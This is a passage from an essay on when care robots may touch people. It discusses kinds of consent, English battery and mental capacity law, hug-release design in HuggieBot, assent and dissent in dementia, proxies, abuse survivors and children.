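H is the person who consents, A the actions she allows, S the rooms or parts of the body, T the start and end times, and E anything she has ruled out. P records whether the robot may pass the permission on to another robot, and is "no" unless she says otherwise. With P at "no", a second robot that took over because the first one's battery was low would have to ask her again.

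When Maria said "hold my hand", she left most of the details unstated. The robot has to guess the rest, and it should assume she meant only holding, with one hand, for now. She can easily ask for more, but if it starts stroking her wrist, she has to object to something that is already happening. She can't withdraw her permission while she is asleep, so the robot should let go when she nods off, unless she has told it to stay.

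People can withdraw consent at any time. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) sorts people's signals into those that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for the moment ("not yet"), revoke it or attach a condition. A robot may find it hard to tell "not yet" from a refusal, but it should stop or stay away in both cases. The difference matters only when the robot later decides whether to ask again, because only a person who signals "not yet" has invited it to.

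### Consent to treatment, data collection and a robot in the room

Consent to treatment covers a particular procedure and its risks. A man who agrees to let a robot bend his knee for physiotherapy hasn't agreed to a pat on the shoulder afterwards. Staff may also have good medical reasons to persuade him to do the exercises, but nobody has a good reason to persuade him to accept the pat.

When robotics researchers discuss consent, they most often mean consent to data collection. Lintvedt criticises them for using "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and for concentrating on information about people, although a robot also intrudes on their physical privacy. European data protection law sets a high standard, requiring consent to be free, specific, informed, unambiguous and open to withdrawal. But Haklidir notes that its drafters were thinking of data processing, not of physical acts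 by machines. A resident who agrees to let the robot film her has not agreed to let it touch her, and another may want it to hold her hand but not to store her pulse.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to Haklidir, it requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of robots sharing a space with people, but not to make the robots check that those people have agreed to the robots' actions.

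Accepting a robot in the room is an even weaker commitment, and often not everyone there has made it. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide for designers, describes consent as spread over time and over many people, including bystanders who never chose to use the robot. Ruth may put up with the robot in the lounge because her neighbours enjoy it. Her staying in her chair when it rolls in is not evidence that she consents to being touched.

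### When a robot may presume consent

Sarathy and colleagues take their kinds of consent from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate acts, such as hitting or locking somebody in, for which the victim can sue. Applied to care robots, the kinds look like this:

| Kind of consent | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual, express | She is willing and says so | Maria says "hold my hand" |
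| Actual, inferred | She is willing and her conduct shows it | She takes the hand that the robot holds out |
| Apparent | She is not willing, but the evidence reasonably suggests that she is | She reaches for a cup and the robot takes her hand |
| Presumed | She has not agreed, but would if there were a chance to ask | The robot catches her as she falls |
| Constructive | The law permits the act even if she objects | The robot bars her way into a burning room |
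| Reluctant | She goes along with it without wanting it | She lets it pat her so as not to offend the staff |

Actual consent is a state of mind, so a robot can't observe it and must rely on words and gestures, which may be strong or weak evidence. When that evidence is misleading, apparent consent may excuse the touch, though Sarathy and colleagues think the touch is still morally wrong. The excuse is weaker for a robot than for a nurse who misreads a gesture once, because every robot of the same model will repeat the mistake, and after the first few complaints its maker can hardly call the error reasonable.

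Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a robot should ever presume consent, and whether designers should limit this to a few specific behaviours. They leave the answer open, but their examples suggest that a robot could presume consent when there is no time to ask, as when a man pushes a child out of the path of a car. They also suggest it could do so when there is time to ask but the contact is slight and customary, as when a woman taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions.

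Neither justification applies to a robot stroking Ruth to comfort her, because it has time to ask her and there is no custom of machines stroking people who cry. If she is too upset to answer, she is also too upset for the robot to work out what she would have said, and it should fetch a carer. But few people would want a robot to wait for permission before catching her when she trips.

### What the law allows without asking

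In England, touching someone without consent can be a crime, called battery, even if it does no harm. In the leading case, *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a police officer who had no power to arrest a woman took her by the arm to stop her walking away. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Interactive key cases*, the court held that this was battery because the hold was unwanted and went beyond normal social touching.

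Robert Goff, one of the judges, started from the principle that any touching, however slight, may be battery, but made an exception for contact that is generally acceptable in daily life. People can't complain if shoppers jostle them in a supermarket, or if a fellow guest at a party seizes their hand or, within reason, slaps their back. People may also touch someone to get their attention, but they may not restrain that person or keep touching them when they are plainly ignoring it.

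Good intentions don't extend implied consent either. In *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions*, Marland had found his drunk partner walking along a road at night. He took her by the shoulders to get her to his car, though he knew she didn't want him to, and when he let go she fell. He argued that he was protecting her, but the High Court judge Steyn (2023) upheld his conviction because nobody can rely on implied consent to touch someone they know has refused. She contrasted an earlier case in which a police officer lawfully steadied a drunk woman on steep steps without acting against her will. A carer who sends a robot to stroke Ruth for her own good, knowing that she has refused, would be in a position much like Marland's.

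A robot can't commit battery, since the crime requires a person to apply force intentionally or recklessly. A remote operator who moves the arm could be that person. If the robot acts by itself, a court would presumably look at whoever set it to pat people, who might say they believed the residents consented. An honest belief in consent is a defence in English criminal law even if it is unreasonable, but in the tort law that Sarathy and colleagues describe, the belief has to be reasonable.

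Judges developed Goff's allowance for contact between people, but there are fair arguments for extending it to machines. His test is whether people generally accept the contact, which doesn't obviously depend on who or what makes it. If a delivery robot brushes a man's sleeve in a hospital corridor, he has no more to complain about than if a porter's trolley had done it. Customs also change, and in a home where a robot shakes hands every morning, its handshake may become as ordinary as a person's. Sarathy and colleagues add that a care robot that needed approval for every movement would burden the people it was helping.

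However, the allowance assumes that people who go out into society accept some risk of contact. Ruth was at home when the care home brought the robot to her. A touch to get her attention may use no more contact than necessary, and a robot with a loudspeaker rarely needs any. Friendly touch between people is also reciprocal. Berzuk and colleagues point out that people expect others to be about as open to influence and hurt as they are, and robots are not. A robot feels nothing if it touches the wrong person, whereas a party guest who slaps the wrong person on the back is embarrassed and learns from it.

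The allowance plausibly covers accidental brushes, and perhaps a tap on the shoulder of someone who hasn't heard the fire alarm. It much less plausibly covers stroking a crying woman's arm, which many human visitors would hesitate to do without asking. Even a lawful touch can be *unwelcome touch*, meaning contact the person did not want, whether or not it caused physical harm.

### Asking, announcing, offering and standing permission

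Asking aloud gives the clearest evidence of consent, because the person is answering about a specific touch. HRI Value Compass mentions users who would like a robot to "knock" or ask before it enters their personal space.

Saying yes is usually easier than saying no. Maria may agree to be polite, or because she is afraid of seeming difficult to the staff she depends on. A robot's physical presence also adds pressure. Berzuk and colleagues cite experiments in which people complied more with a physical robot than with a character on a screen. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script matched to their culture, and another persuaded people to pour orange juice over a plant. People who will do that on a robot's instructions may well accept a pat they don't want. Some will agree to avoid hurting the robot's feelings, even though it has none.

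The wording of the question can reduce this pressure. If the robot asks "Would you like me to hold your hand, or would you rather be left alone?", Maria can choose either option without rejecting the robot, whereas answering no to "Can I hold your hand?" is a rejection. The robot should also ask only once, because asking again implies that her first answer was wrong.

**Announcing** means saying "I'm going to put my hand on your arm" and then doing it. The person has a moment to object, but if she says nothing, the robot goes ahead. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who keeps quiet while the driver takes her through a part of town connected with a past trauma. The driver could argue that she seemed to consent, but her consent was reluctant at best. A resident may likewise stay silent because she is content, because she is frightened, or because she needs half a minute to produce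 a word.

Announcing a touch works best within a task the person has already agreed to. Someone being washed would soon tire of being asked before every movement of the cloth. But announcing is too weak for affectionate touch, and the Georgia Tech students' reactions suggest it may not even reassure people.

**Offering and waiting** lets the person make the final movement. If the robot holds out a hand and Maria takes it, her action shows her consent and limits it to the hand and the moment she chose.

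Meng and Cruz (2026) argue in *Initiation Safety* that a robot should try small, reversible movements before doing anything it can't take back. Many robots start talking to someone as soon as a score for how engaged she looks passes a threshold, but Meng and Cruz object that seeing a person is not the same as having her consent. They programmed a humanoid to turn its head towards someone who made brief eye contact, then its body if she kept paying attention, and let it speak only after that. In a replay of one recorded encounter, a robot with a simple threshold would have spoken after about 3 seconds, while theirs waited about 10. They don't yet know whether people prefer this, and they leave reaching and approaching to later work. But the principle fits touch even better than speech, because the robot can lower an outstretched hand if Maria ignores it.

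An offer puts pressure on people too, because it feels rude to ignore an outstretched hand. Some people won't understand the gesture unless the robot also explains it, and others are too weak to reach. An offer can also serve somebody else's purpose. In an experiment in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), people pumped up balloons on a screen, taking more risk the more they pumped. When participants wanted to stop early and move on to the next balloon, the robot urged them to keep going and invited them to shake hands, give it a high-five or touch its head. They could decline, but they may not have realised that the invitation was part of an attempt to make them take more risks.

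**Standing permission** is an agreement made in advance, such as a note in the care plan that Maria likes the robot to hold her hand at night. The robot doesn't have to ask her every time, and she can think it over during the day without the robot waiting for an answer. But she may feel differently when the time comes.

Haklidir suggests a score for deciding when an old permission needs renewing. With the example weights for a hospital, it is:

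Γ = 0.4·I + 0.2·t + 0.2·D + 0.2·A

Each term runs from 0 to 1. I is how irreversible the act is, t is the time since the person agreed (as a share of eight hours), D is the number of robots the permission has passed through (as a share of five), and A is how vague the permission was. The robot has to ask again if the score is above 0.45. Giving someone medicine three hours after a vague yes that passed through three robots scores 0.495, while moving a pillow scores 0.215.

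The score alone would let consent to a pat on the hand last too long. Haklidir counts physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, so I is at least 0.7. With one robot and a slightly vague permission (0.3), the pat scores 0.405 after an hour and doesn't pass 0.45 for nearly three hours. A yes at four in the afternoon would still count at a quarter to seven, when the resident may be in a completely different state. Haklidir avoids this with a separate rule that irreversible acts, including both surgical incisions and contact with a vulnerable person, always need fresh consent, whatever their score.

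This is a sensible default, but it would be unkind to some people. A man with ALS who types with his eyes might prefer to give permission once for the robot to rest a hand on his shoulder when he is in pain. Under Haklidir's rule, he would have to spell out his agreement every time. If he has thought about it and can stop the robot quickly, for example with a long blink that it reliably recognises, his standing permission deserves more weight than the rule gives it. Maria can answer in a second, so the robot would do better to treat the note in her care plan as a reason to offer its hand.

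### Starting and ending a hug

It is especially important that people can withdraw their consent to a hug. If a robot is stroking Maria's forearm, she can pull her arm away even if the robot doesn't notice that she wants it to stop. If it is hugging her, its arms are closed behind her back, and she may be unable to leave until it lets go.

Block, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *The Six Hug Commandments*, designed a robot called HuggieBot 2.0 for this kind of contact. It has padded arms, an inflated chest, heating pads and a sweatshirt. They followed six rules, according to which a hugging robot should:

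1. be soft;
2. be warm;
3. be about the size of an adult;
4. see a person approaching and react, so that nobody has to press a button;
5. fit its embrace to the person's size and position;
6. reliably let go when the person wants to end the hug, wherever her arms are.

The last rule was necessary because people could only get free from an earlier version of the robot by pressing a sensor at a particular place on its back, which didn't come naturally to all of them.

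HuggieBot 2.0 starts a hug when its camera sees someone approach steadily to within 2.45 metres. It asks "Can I have a hug, please?" and closes its arms. Block and colleagues describe no pause for an answer, so walking towards the robot effectively counts as a yes. Treating an approach as consent was reasonable for volunteers who had come to hug a robot, but a care home resident who walks towards it may be on her way to the toilet.

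The robot has two ways of detecting that someone wants to end a hug. An air chamber in its back registers the pressure of the person's arms, and the robot lets go when the pressure drops because the person has let go. It also opens its arms if the person leans back against them hard enough to put a torque of 20 newton metres on one of its shoulder or elbow joints. At 40 centimetres from the joint, that takes a push of about 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

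Both methods work best for people who wanted the hug, and neither responds to the word "stop". Someone who stands stiffly with her arms at her sides never presses on the chamber, so the robot can't detect her letting go. She has to lean back instead, and may not be able to push hard enough if she is frail. She also can't easily force the robot's arms open, because the joints are hard to move by hand while the power is on.

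Block and colleagues tested the robot with 32 adults aged 21 to 60. Each person had eight hugs, one for each combination of three features. Either the person's approach or a key press started the hug. The robot either fitted its arms to the person or closed them to a fixed position. It let go either when it detected that the person wanted to leave or one second after its arms closed. After each hug, people rated how friendly, safe, socially intelligent, enjoyable and natural it was.

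Fitting the arms to the person improved every rating except safety, which was high throughout. How the hug started and how it ended made no significant difference to the ratings. In comments, though, eight people said they preferred not having to press a key to start the hug, and 17 preferred the robot to let go when they let go.

The robot's slow arms may explain the weak result for starting the hug. People who walked up to it often had to wait for the arms to close, while those who pressed a key could time their approach. They may also have rated only the hug and ignored the key press. The robot's question may have confused people too, since it asked for a hug when they were already coming to give it one.

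The result for letting go is very weak evidence about consent, because the timed hugs were so short. People who complained about them felt the robot had let go too soon. "He didn't want to hug me!" said one. The experiment therefore compared a robot that let go on request with one that often let go early. No condition made people stay in a hug after they wanted to leave, and one that did would have been hard to justify. Everyone had also volunteered for a study of a hugging robot, learned beforehand how to get free and practised until they felt ready. Nobody refused a hug, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would treat someone who didn't want one.

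A robot's ability to let go reliably matters because consent ends when a person changes her mind. If she agrees to a hug and the robot misses her signal to stop, the rest of the hug is unwelcome touch, and under the distinction in *Collins v Wilcock* it is closer to restraint than to a pat on the back. Reliable release also limits the harm from a hug that the robot starts by mistake, which lasts only a few seconds if it ends at her first movement. A hug she can't leave may frighten her for much longer, even if she asked for it.

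A hugging robot should therefore let go at the slightest sign that the person wants to be released, even though some people will feel rejected when it lets go too early. For holding hands, the robot can keep its palm open and facing up, so that Maria can rest her hand on it and lift it off whenever she likes. This is simpler because the robot doesn't have to detect anything.

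## Capacity, assent and refusal in people who cannot fully consent

Maria could tell the robot what she wanted, but Ruth, who has moderate dementia and is crying in the lounge, might not be able to. If she can decide whether a machine should hold her hand, the robot needs her consent, as it would anyone else's. If she can't, somebody has to work out what she wants by considering her behaviour and her past and asking the people who know her.

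### Capacity for one decision at one moment

English law presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, she lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable, at that time, to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate her choice. Nobody may conclude that she lacks capacity merely from her age, appearance or condition. She counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures, and she may still have capacity if she forgets it soon afterwards. Age UK's *One minute guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists blinking an eye and squeezing a hand as ways to communicate a decision.

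The statement "Ruth lacks capacity" is therefore incomplete. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, advise researchers always to name the decision. Someone may be able to agree to a single interview about her day centre but not to a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug. They add that people may have to meet a higher standard when the risks are higher.

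Holding a robot's hand and agreeing to live with the robot are about as far apart as those two studies:

| She must be able to | Hold its hand for a few minutes | Live with it for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | A machine will hold her hand and let go if she pulls | It has cameras, other people may see the recordings, and its maker may change how it behaves |
| Retain | The explanation, until she has answered | The main facts, while she compares the alternatives |
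| Weigh | Whether she would like that now | Company against privacy, cost and perhaps fewer visits |
| Communicate | A word, a nod or taking the hand | A clear answer about the whole arrangement |

Many people with moderate dementia could probably meet the requirements in the middle column, and their yes would then be full consent, whatever their diagnosis. Edith couldn't, because she thinks the robot is her dead husband. A hug requires more understanding than holding hands, because the person has to realize that the robot's arms will close behind her back.

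Largent and colleagues suggest not assessing people with dementia in the late afternoon or evening, when their symptoms can worsen. Staff could ask Ruth in the morning, but her answer, like the note in Maria's care plan, would only be a reason for the robot to offer its hand that evening.

Carers face a harder version of this problem when two residents with dementia become intimate. Syme's *Rethinking Sexual Consent* describes criteria that an international panel of experts agreed on for judging whether such a resident can consent to sex. They include being alert enough to make contact, showing agreement or disagreement, and being able to start and stop. The last is useful for robots too, because staff can see whether Ruth takes a hand and lets go when she has had enough, but they can't observe how she weighs information.

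### Acting for someone who cannot decide

If Ruth can't make the decision, English law requires whoever acts for her to do what is in her best interests. They must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and involve her as far as they can. They must also consider her past and present wishes, her values and anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. Where practicable, they must consult her carers and others interested in her welfare. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check Ruth's capacity, and reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that holding her hand is in her best interests, has the same legal protection as if Ruth had agreed.

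This protection suits an autonomous robot badly because it depends on what a person checked and believed. A nurse who sits down beside Ruth can check in a moment. If the robot acts while both carers are in other rooms, nobody has checked that evening, and the home would have to argue that a belief its staff formed days earlier was good enough.

The protection also has limits when someone resists. Using force to do something a person resists counts as restraint, which is lawful only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her and it is proportionate to that harm. Gripping Ruth's arm to stop her falling downstairs could meet this test, but gripping it to finish a comforting stroke could not.

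Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and told states to replace substituted decisions, which somebody else makes for the person, with supported ones, which the person makes with help. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee says the decision should rest on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of a judgement about her best interests.

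Helping someone decide about touch could be quite simple. A carer Ruth trusts could speak to her in her first language, demonstrate the robot's grip, as for Maria, and wait. Largent and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a memory aid improved the ability of people with Alzheimer's to consent to research.

Critics reply that some people express nothing that anyone can interpret with confidence, so a "best interpretation" is still somebody else's decision. That is a serious problem for decisions about surgery or money, but it matters less for affectionate touch, because if nobody can tell whether a woman wants a robot to stroke her, the robot can leave her alone. If staff believe stroking would calm Ruth but she seems not to want it, a best-interests judgement might favour going ahead, at least until she resisted, while the committee's approach would not.

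### What a ruling about locked doors means for touch

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave more legal weight to the present feelings of people without capacity. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, a case about confinement in care, the court held that someone who lacks capacity to decide where she lives can still validly consent to being confined there, if she is aware enough of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. The court overruled its own 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*.

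*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that this threshold is lower than the one in the 2005 Act. A resident may have given tacit consent if she understands her situation and has a realistic chance to object but does not object. Her compliance is weaker evidence of consent if she is on sedatives that could suppress objections, and nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

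Even if a resident's contentment is enough to justify a locked door, it may not be enough to justify a robot's pat on the arm. The judges were interpreting the human right to liberty and did not change the rules on touching people. Staff can also observe over weeks whether a resident is content with her home, whereas a pat is over before she has a realistic chance to object.

Some of the court's reasoning would give wrong answers if applied to touch. The judges held that someone too disabled to move or to form a wish to leave isn't deprived of liberty, because nobody is preventing her from doing anything. But a robot can still touch her against her wishes. The judges also found that one young woman's occasional outbursts did not undermine her consent to living in her home, but if someone has an outburst when a robot touches her arm, the robot should stop at once.

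According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, three charities that had intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". One danger is that institutions see contentment where it suits them, and a care home that has just paid for a robot has a reason to see its residents as content.

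### Assent and dissent

*Assent* is a sign of willingness from someone who lacks the capacity for full consent. *Dissent* is any verbal or bodily sign of unwillingness, whatever the person's capacity. Largent and colleagues explain that, to assent to research, a person needs at least a minimal understanding of what it involves and some way to communicate a choice. Dissent generally doesn't require any understanding or a reason. So a woman who has no idea what the robot is can't assent to its touch, but she can refuse it.

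Largent and colleagues think that sustained dissent should normally be decisive, even if a relative has given permission. They allow a narrow exception for research that offers a person a direct benefit she can't get any other way. A robot's affectionate touch is unlikely to qualify, since a carer or a cushion may comfort her just as well.

They also recommend leaving people out of research if their response remains ambiguous. Researchers did this in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people with dementia move. They asked for assent shortly before each filming session and gave the person time to respond. If they were unsure what someone was expressing, they left that person out.

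### How far the body can be trusted

Carers of people with advanced dementia see refusals every day, mostly during washing and dressing. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* lists stiffening, gripping things and verbal or physical aggression. It notes that some researchers regard these as meaningful communication about the care, while others would see symptoms of dementia. Professionals interviewed for *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (Ware, Rigaud and colleagues, 2025) also mentioned turning away, grimacing and shouting.

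Each of these signs can have another cause:

| What the person does | Likely meaning | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leans in or takes the hand | Assent | Poor hearing, a wish to stand up, a reflex |
| Turns away or grimaces | Dissent | Glare, noise, pain somewhere else |
| Stiffens | Dissent | Parkinson's disease, cold, involuntary muscle resistance |
| Pushes or shouts | Dissent | Fear of something else in the room |
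| Grips | Either | Fear of falling, a reflex |
| Stays still | Neither | Contentment, sleep, sedation, fear, slow reactions |

When a resident grasps a robot's offered hand, the grasp may be a reflex and not a sign of assent. Babies close their fingers around anything that strokes their palm, and this reflex can return in advanced dementia. The resident may not want to hold the robot's hand, and may then be unable to let go easily. Staff would do better to look for other responses, such as drawing the hand closer or stroking it back.

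Largent and colleagues give the example of someone who walks out of an examination room and may be dissenting, or may be agitated and need treatment. They suggest trying to find out what is wrong, without cajoling, and seeing whether the objection persists. That makes sense for research that could help the person. When a robot is touching someone, it is better to stop first and look for the cause afterwards. If Ruth stiffened because her hip hurt, nothing is lost when the robot takes its hand away, though she still needs a carer.

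Nobody knows precisely how often carers interpret these signs correctly. Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, studied 130 people with advanced dementia, each paired with a family carer or care worker. On a questionnaire, carers reported fewer refusals from people who could do more for themselves. But a carer who took stiffening for a symptom, or didn't notice it, would not have reported it as a refusal.

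Stillness is the most dangerous sign to misread because treating it as assent is so convenient. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 residents would welcome a robot's touch and 40 would not, and that 50 of the first group and 20 of the second stay still when its hand approaches. A robot that took stillness for assent would be wrong about 20 of the 70 who stay still, or two in seven. It would do worse on a ward where many people take sedatives.

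### How professionals ask

Ware and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals in and around Paris in 2022, mostly doctors and psychologists, who had used robots such as PARO and Nao with older people. A geriatrician pointed out that legal consent means understanding the situation, considering the alternatives, choosing, and keeping to the choice over time, which many people with dementia can't do. Institutions therefore often get general consent to the home's activities from residents or relatives on admission, and staff then check for the resident's assent throughout each session.

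In principle, the professionals set a strict standard. One geriatrician said they take even slight disagreement as a refusal. But the practices they described were looser. A psychologist described placing the robot on a seated patient and watching how she reacted, without necessarily asking. An activity leader said that if people don't scream, cry or try to leave, "maybe there's something we can build on", a standard that would count a frightened patient who sits still as having agreed.

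The looser practice is defensible with a toy seal because a trained person is present and can lift it off the patient. One psychologist said they never leave a patient with dementia alone with a robot. But a company that copied the practice into a robot with arms would be applying the same low standard without anyone watching.

The professionals also did not consider one refusal final. Some residents who refused at first, including a group who asked whether staff took them for fools, later came back to see what was going on. Staff therefore tried again on other days, but did not insist if a person refused every time. A robot could follow this approach if a human decides when to try again. Otherwise a resident may have to refuse the same machine every evening, and may eventually give in because she is tired of refusing.

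Ware and colleagues interviewed no residents or relatives, so the study describes what professionals think they see. It is still valuable because these professionals had watched many reactions to robots at close range.

### How robot trials obtained agreement

Researchers have mostly asked relatives for consent first, and then residents. In the Japanese trial that compared one and three PARO sessions a week, Inoue and colleagues got signed consent from family members or guardians and asked the residents aloud whenever possible. Several staff members then confirmed on the day that each resident was well and willing. Dinesen and colleagues report that some residents in the Danish nursing homes that tried LOVOT signed for themselves, but that a spouse, son or daughter acting as guardian signed for most.

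Otaka, Osawa and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, divided 29 Japanese nursing home residents by the severity of their dementia. Those with milder dementia gave their own consent. For those with more severe dementia, a relative consented, and the researchers also explained the procedure in plain language and asked for the resident's approval. The division is practical, but Largent and colleagues warn that neither a diagnosis nor a cognitive test score generally settles whether someone has capacity. Some residents in the second group might have been able to consent for themselves to holding a toy cat for half a minute.

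The way Otaka and colleagues introduced the robots is worth copying. A familiar member of staff put each robot on the desk, made it produce a sound, and then encouraged the resident to touch it. Each stage lasted about 30 seconds unless the resident refused, so the resident had two chances to refuse before any contact.

In *Distributed agency in HRI*, a study in a Danish home for people with severe dementia, guardians gave consent. The researchers did not approach residents with questions, because residents are easily overwhelmed by having to make decisions. Instead, they let only residents start physical contact. The risk of overwhelming such people is a good argument for a robot to hold out its hand and say very little, although they may find a silent gesture hard to understand.

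Some researchers rely more on the patient. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* enrolled patients on a specialist dementia ward if they gave verbal assent, which an assistant checked against their facial expressions and body language. The study informed families through posters. *The Impact of Implementing a Namaste Care Intervention in UK Care Homes* studied a care programme for people with advanced dementia. None of the participants had capacity to consent, so for each one, someone who knew them well advised on whether they would have wanted to take part. The researchers also went by the participants' own words and behaviour throughout.

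The last arrangement suits affectionate touch best. A daughter can say that her mother likes a hand on the shoulder, which a stranger couldn't guess, and her mother can still shrug it off.

### When a person has changed

Past and present wishes usually agree, but dementia can change how someone feels about touch.

> Leonard was a reserved man who shook hands only when he had to. He often told his daughters that he couldn't bear people pawing at him. Now he has severe dementia, and he reaches for the hand of everyone who passes and holds it against his cheek.

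> Joan used to hug everybody, including the postman. When she learned she had dementia, she wrote that she wanted plenty of hugs until she died, from robots too if there was nobody else. Now she stiffens and pulls away when anyone puts an arm around her.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), gives priority to the earlier person. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as being loyal or independent. His argument goes roughly as follows:

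1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values.
2. Someone with severe dementia can no longer see her life as a whole, so she can't exercise autonomy in this sense.
3. She still has critical interests, because what happens to her now can make the life she has led better or worse.
4. Her earlier decisions about her care therefore keep their authority, even if she now wants something else.

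Dworkin accepted that there might be other reasons, such as compassion, to give a happy patient what she wants now, but he thought doing so would still violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this relies too heavily on earlier decisions. People who write instructions about dementia don't know what it will be like for them, and they can't revise the instructions once they find out. Many people also have no overall plan for their lives that dementia could spoil. She thought carers owe more to the person in front of them, whose pleasure and distress are real.

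In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska disputed the second step, arguing that people with Alzheimer's disease can often still value things long after they have lost the ability to consider their lives as a whole. Someone who values an activity doesn't just want to do it; she thinks it is worth doing, and may feel ashamed or diminished if she fails at it. If a patient can still value things in this way, her present values have the authority that Dworkin reserved for her earlier ones, and carers should help her act on them.

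Even on Dworkin's view, Leonard's past avoidance of touch is at most a fairly weak reason not to hold his hand now. If he avoided touch because it felt unpleasant, his interest was experiential, and it disappeared when touch began to feel good. His past counts against holding his hand only if keeping his distance was part of the man he wanted to be, or a matter of religious conviction. Even then, holding his hand would do far less to define his life than a blood transfusion would for a Jehovah's Witness. Dresser would allow the hand-holding. Jaworska would first look for signs that holding on to people matters to him, but it would be strange to refuse him a harmless pleasure because he can't show that he values it.

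So people should hold Leonard's hand when he reaches for theirs, and a robot may let him take its hand. Given his history, though, the robot should not start touching him when he isn't reaching, because his wish to hold a hand doesn't show that he wants anyone to stroke his back. His carers should also check that he isn't reaching because he is frightened or wants to get up.

Joan's case is a harder test of Dworkin's view, because she thought about dementia, wrote down what she wanted and may have regarded warmth as central to her life. Hugging her would still be wrong. A blood transfusion keeps someone alive whether or not she wants it, but a hug that frightens Joan doesn't give her the closeness she asked for. Her carers can look for another kind of closeness that she still enjoys, such as sitting next to her.

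A present refusal of affectionate touch therefore always outweighs an earlier yes, and a clear present wish for it usually outweighs an earlier no. When the person shows neither, the robot should follow their earlier preferences. If Leonard sat motionless, the robot should leave him alone because of what he used to say. If Joan sat motionless, her letter would justify holding out a hand to her, but not hugging her.

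### What a proxy can and cannot decide

A *proxy* is a relative, guardian or other person entitled to decide or advise on someone's behalf. In England, relatives have no general power to consent for an adult. Someone with a lasting power of attorney for welfare, or a court-appointed deputy, may make decisions within their authority, and carers may not act against those decisions except in emergencies. If Ruth's daughter is her attorney and refuses robot touch, the robot must not touch Ruth.

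A proxy's consent to affectionate touch carries less weight than Ruth's own refusal. The proxy must act in her best interests and can't supply the willingness that makes a caress comforting. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf. A hand on the arm is far less serious, but a proxy still can't feel or welcome affection on Ruth's behalf.

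Proxies also make mistakes. Largent and colleagues report that surrogates' expectations often don't match what people say they would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found in a 2006 review that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68% of the time. They may do better on touch, since a wife knows from decades of marriage how her husband likes her to touch him. But he may feel quite differently about being touched by a machine.

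People can help their proxies by writing down their preferences early. A useful note would cover who may touch them, where and in what circumstances, whether a robot may do it, and what they would want done if their preferences later seem to change. In England, carers would have to take such a note into account as a written statement of the person's wishes, but it wouldn't bind them as an advance refusal of treatment does, because a robot's caress isn't treatment.

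### People who have been abused

A care home can't rely on knowing which residents have been abused. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people aged 60 and over experienced some form of abuse in community settings during the past year, and many never tell anyone.

Abuse also makes bodily signs harder to interpret. Some people freeze when they feel threatened, and someone who was repeatedly hurt by an adult in childhood may have learned that the abuse ends sooner if she complies. She may stay still, or even smile, when she does not want to be touched. The relative who gives permission for her may be the person who hurt her, or may not know about the abuse.

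A robot should treat every resident as someone who might have been abused. It should approach from the front, avoid the face, neck and thighs, never hold on, and let the resident make the contact herself. Staff can record "no touch from the robot" without giving a reason, so that a resident doesn't have to disclose her past to avoid being touched.

Removing a robot can cause distress too. A geriatrician in Ware and colleagues' study said that some people with psychotic disorders became intensely anxious or cried when staff took the robot away. Staff should plan how a session will end before starting one with someone who has such a history.

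### Children

Children differ from adults with dementia because their parents have authority over them and because their understanding is growing. The best-interests powers in the 2005 Act don't apply to anyone under 16. Parents normally decide, although since the *Gillick* case in 1985 an English child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI and children* (2026) describes a High Court case that has since applied the Supreme Court's ruling on confinement to under-16s. Judges must therefore also consider how much a younger child's own attitude to confinement counts.

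In research ethics, children have a say, but their parents keep their authority. *A Tale of Two Capacities* explains that a child's assent matters more as she matures, and that near adulthood it can amount to a second consent alongside her parents'. Researchers should respect dissent at any age, including physical signs of distress. Canadian guidelines count embarrassment as distress, which is relevant when a robot hugs a twelve-year-old in front of his friends.

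Parents may sometimes override a child's refusal. They can hold a toddler still for a vaccination because it protects him from disease. There is no comparable reason to make him accept a hug from a robot, so the robot needs the parents' permission and must also stop if the child refuses.

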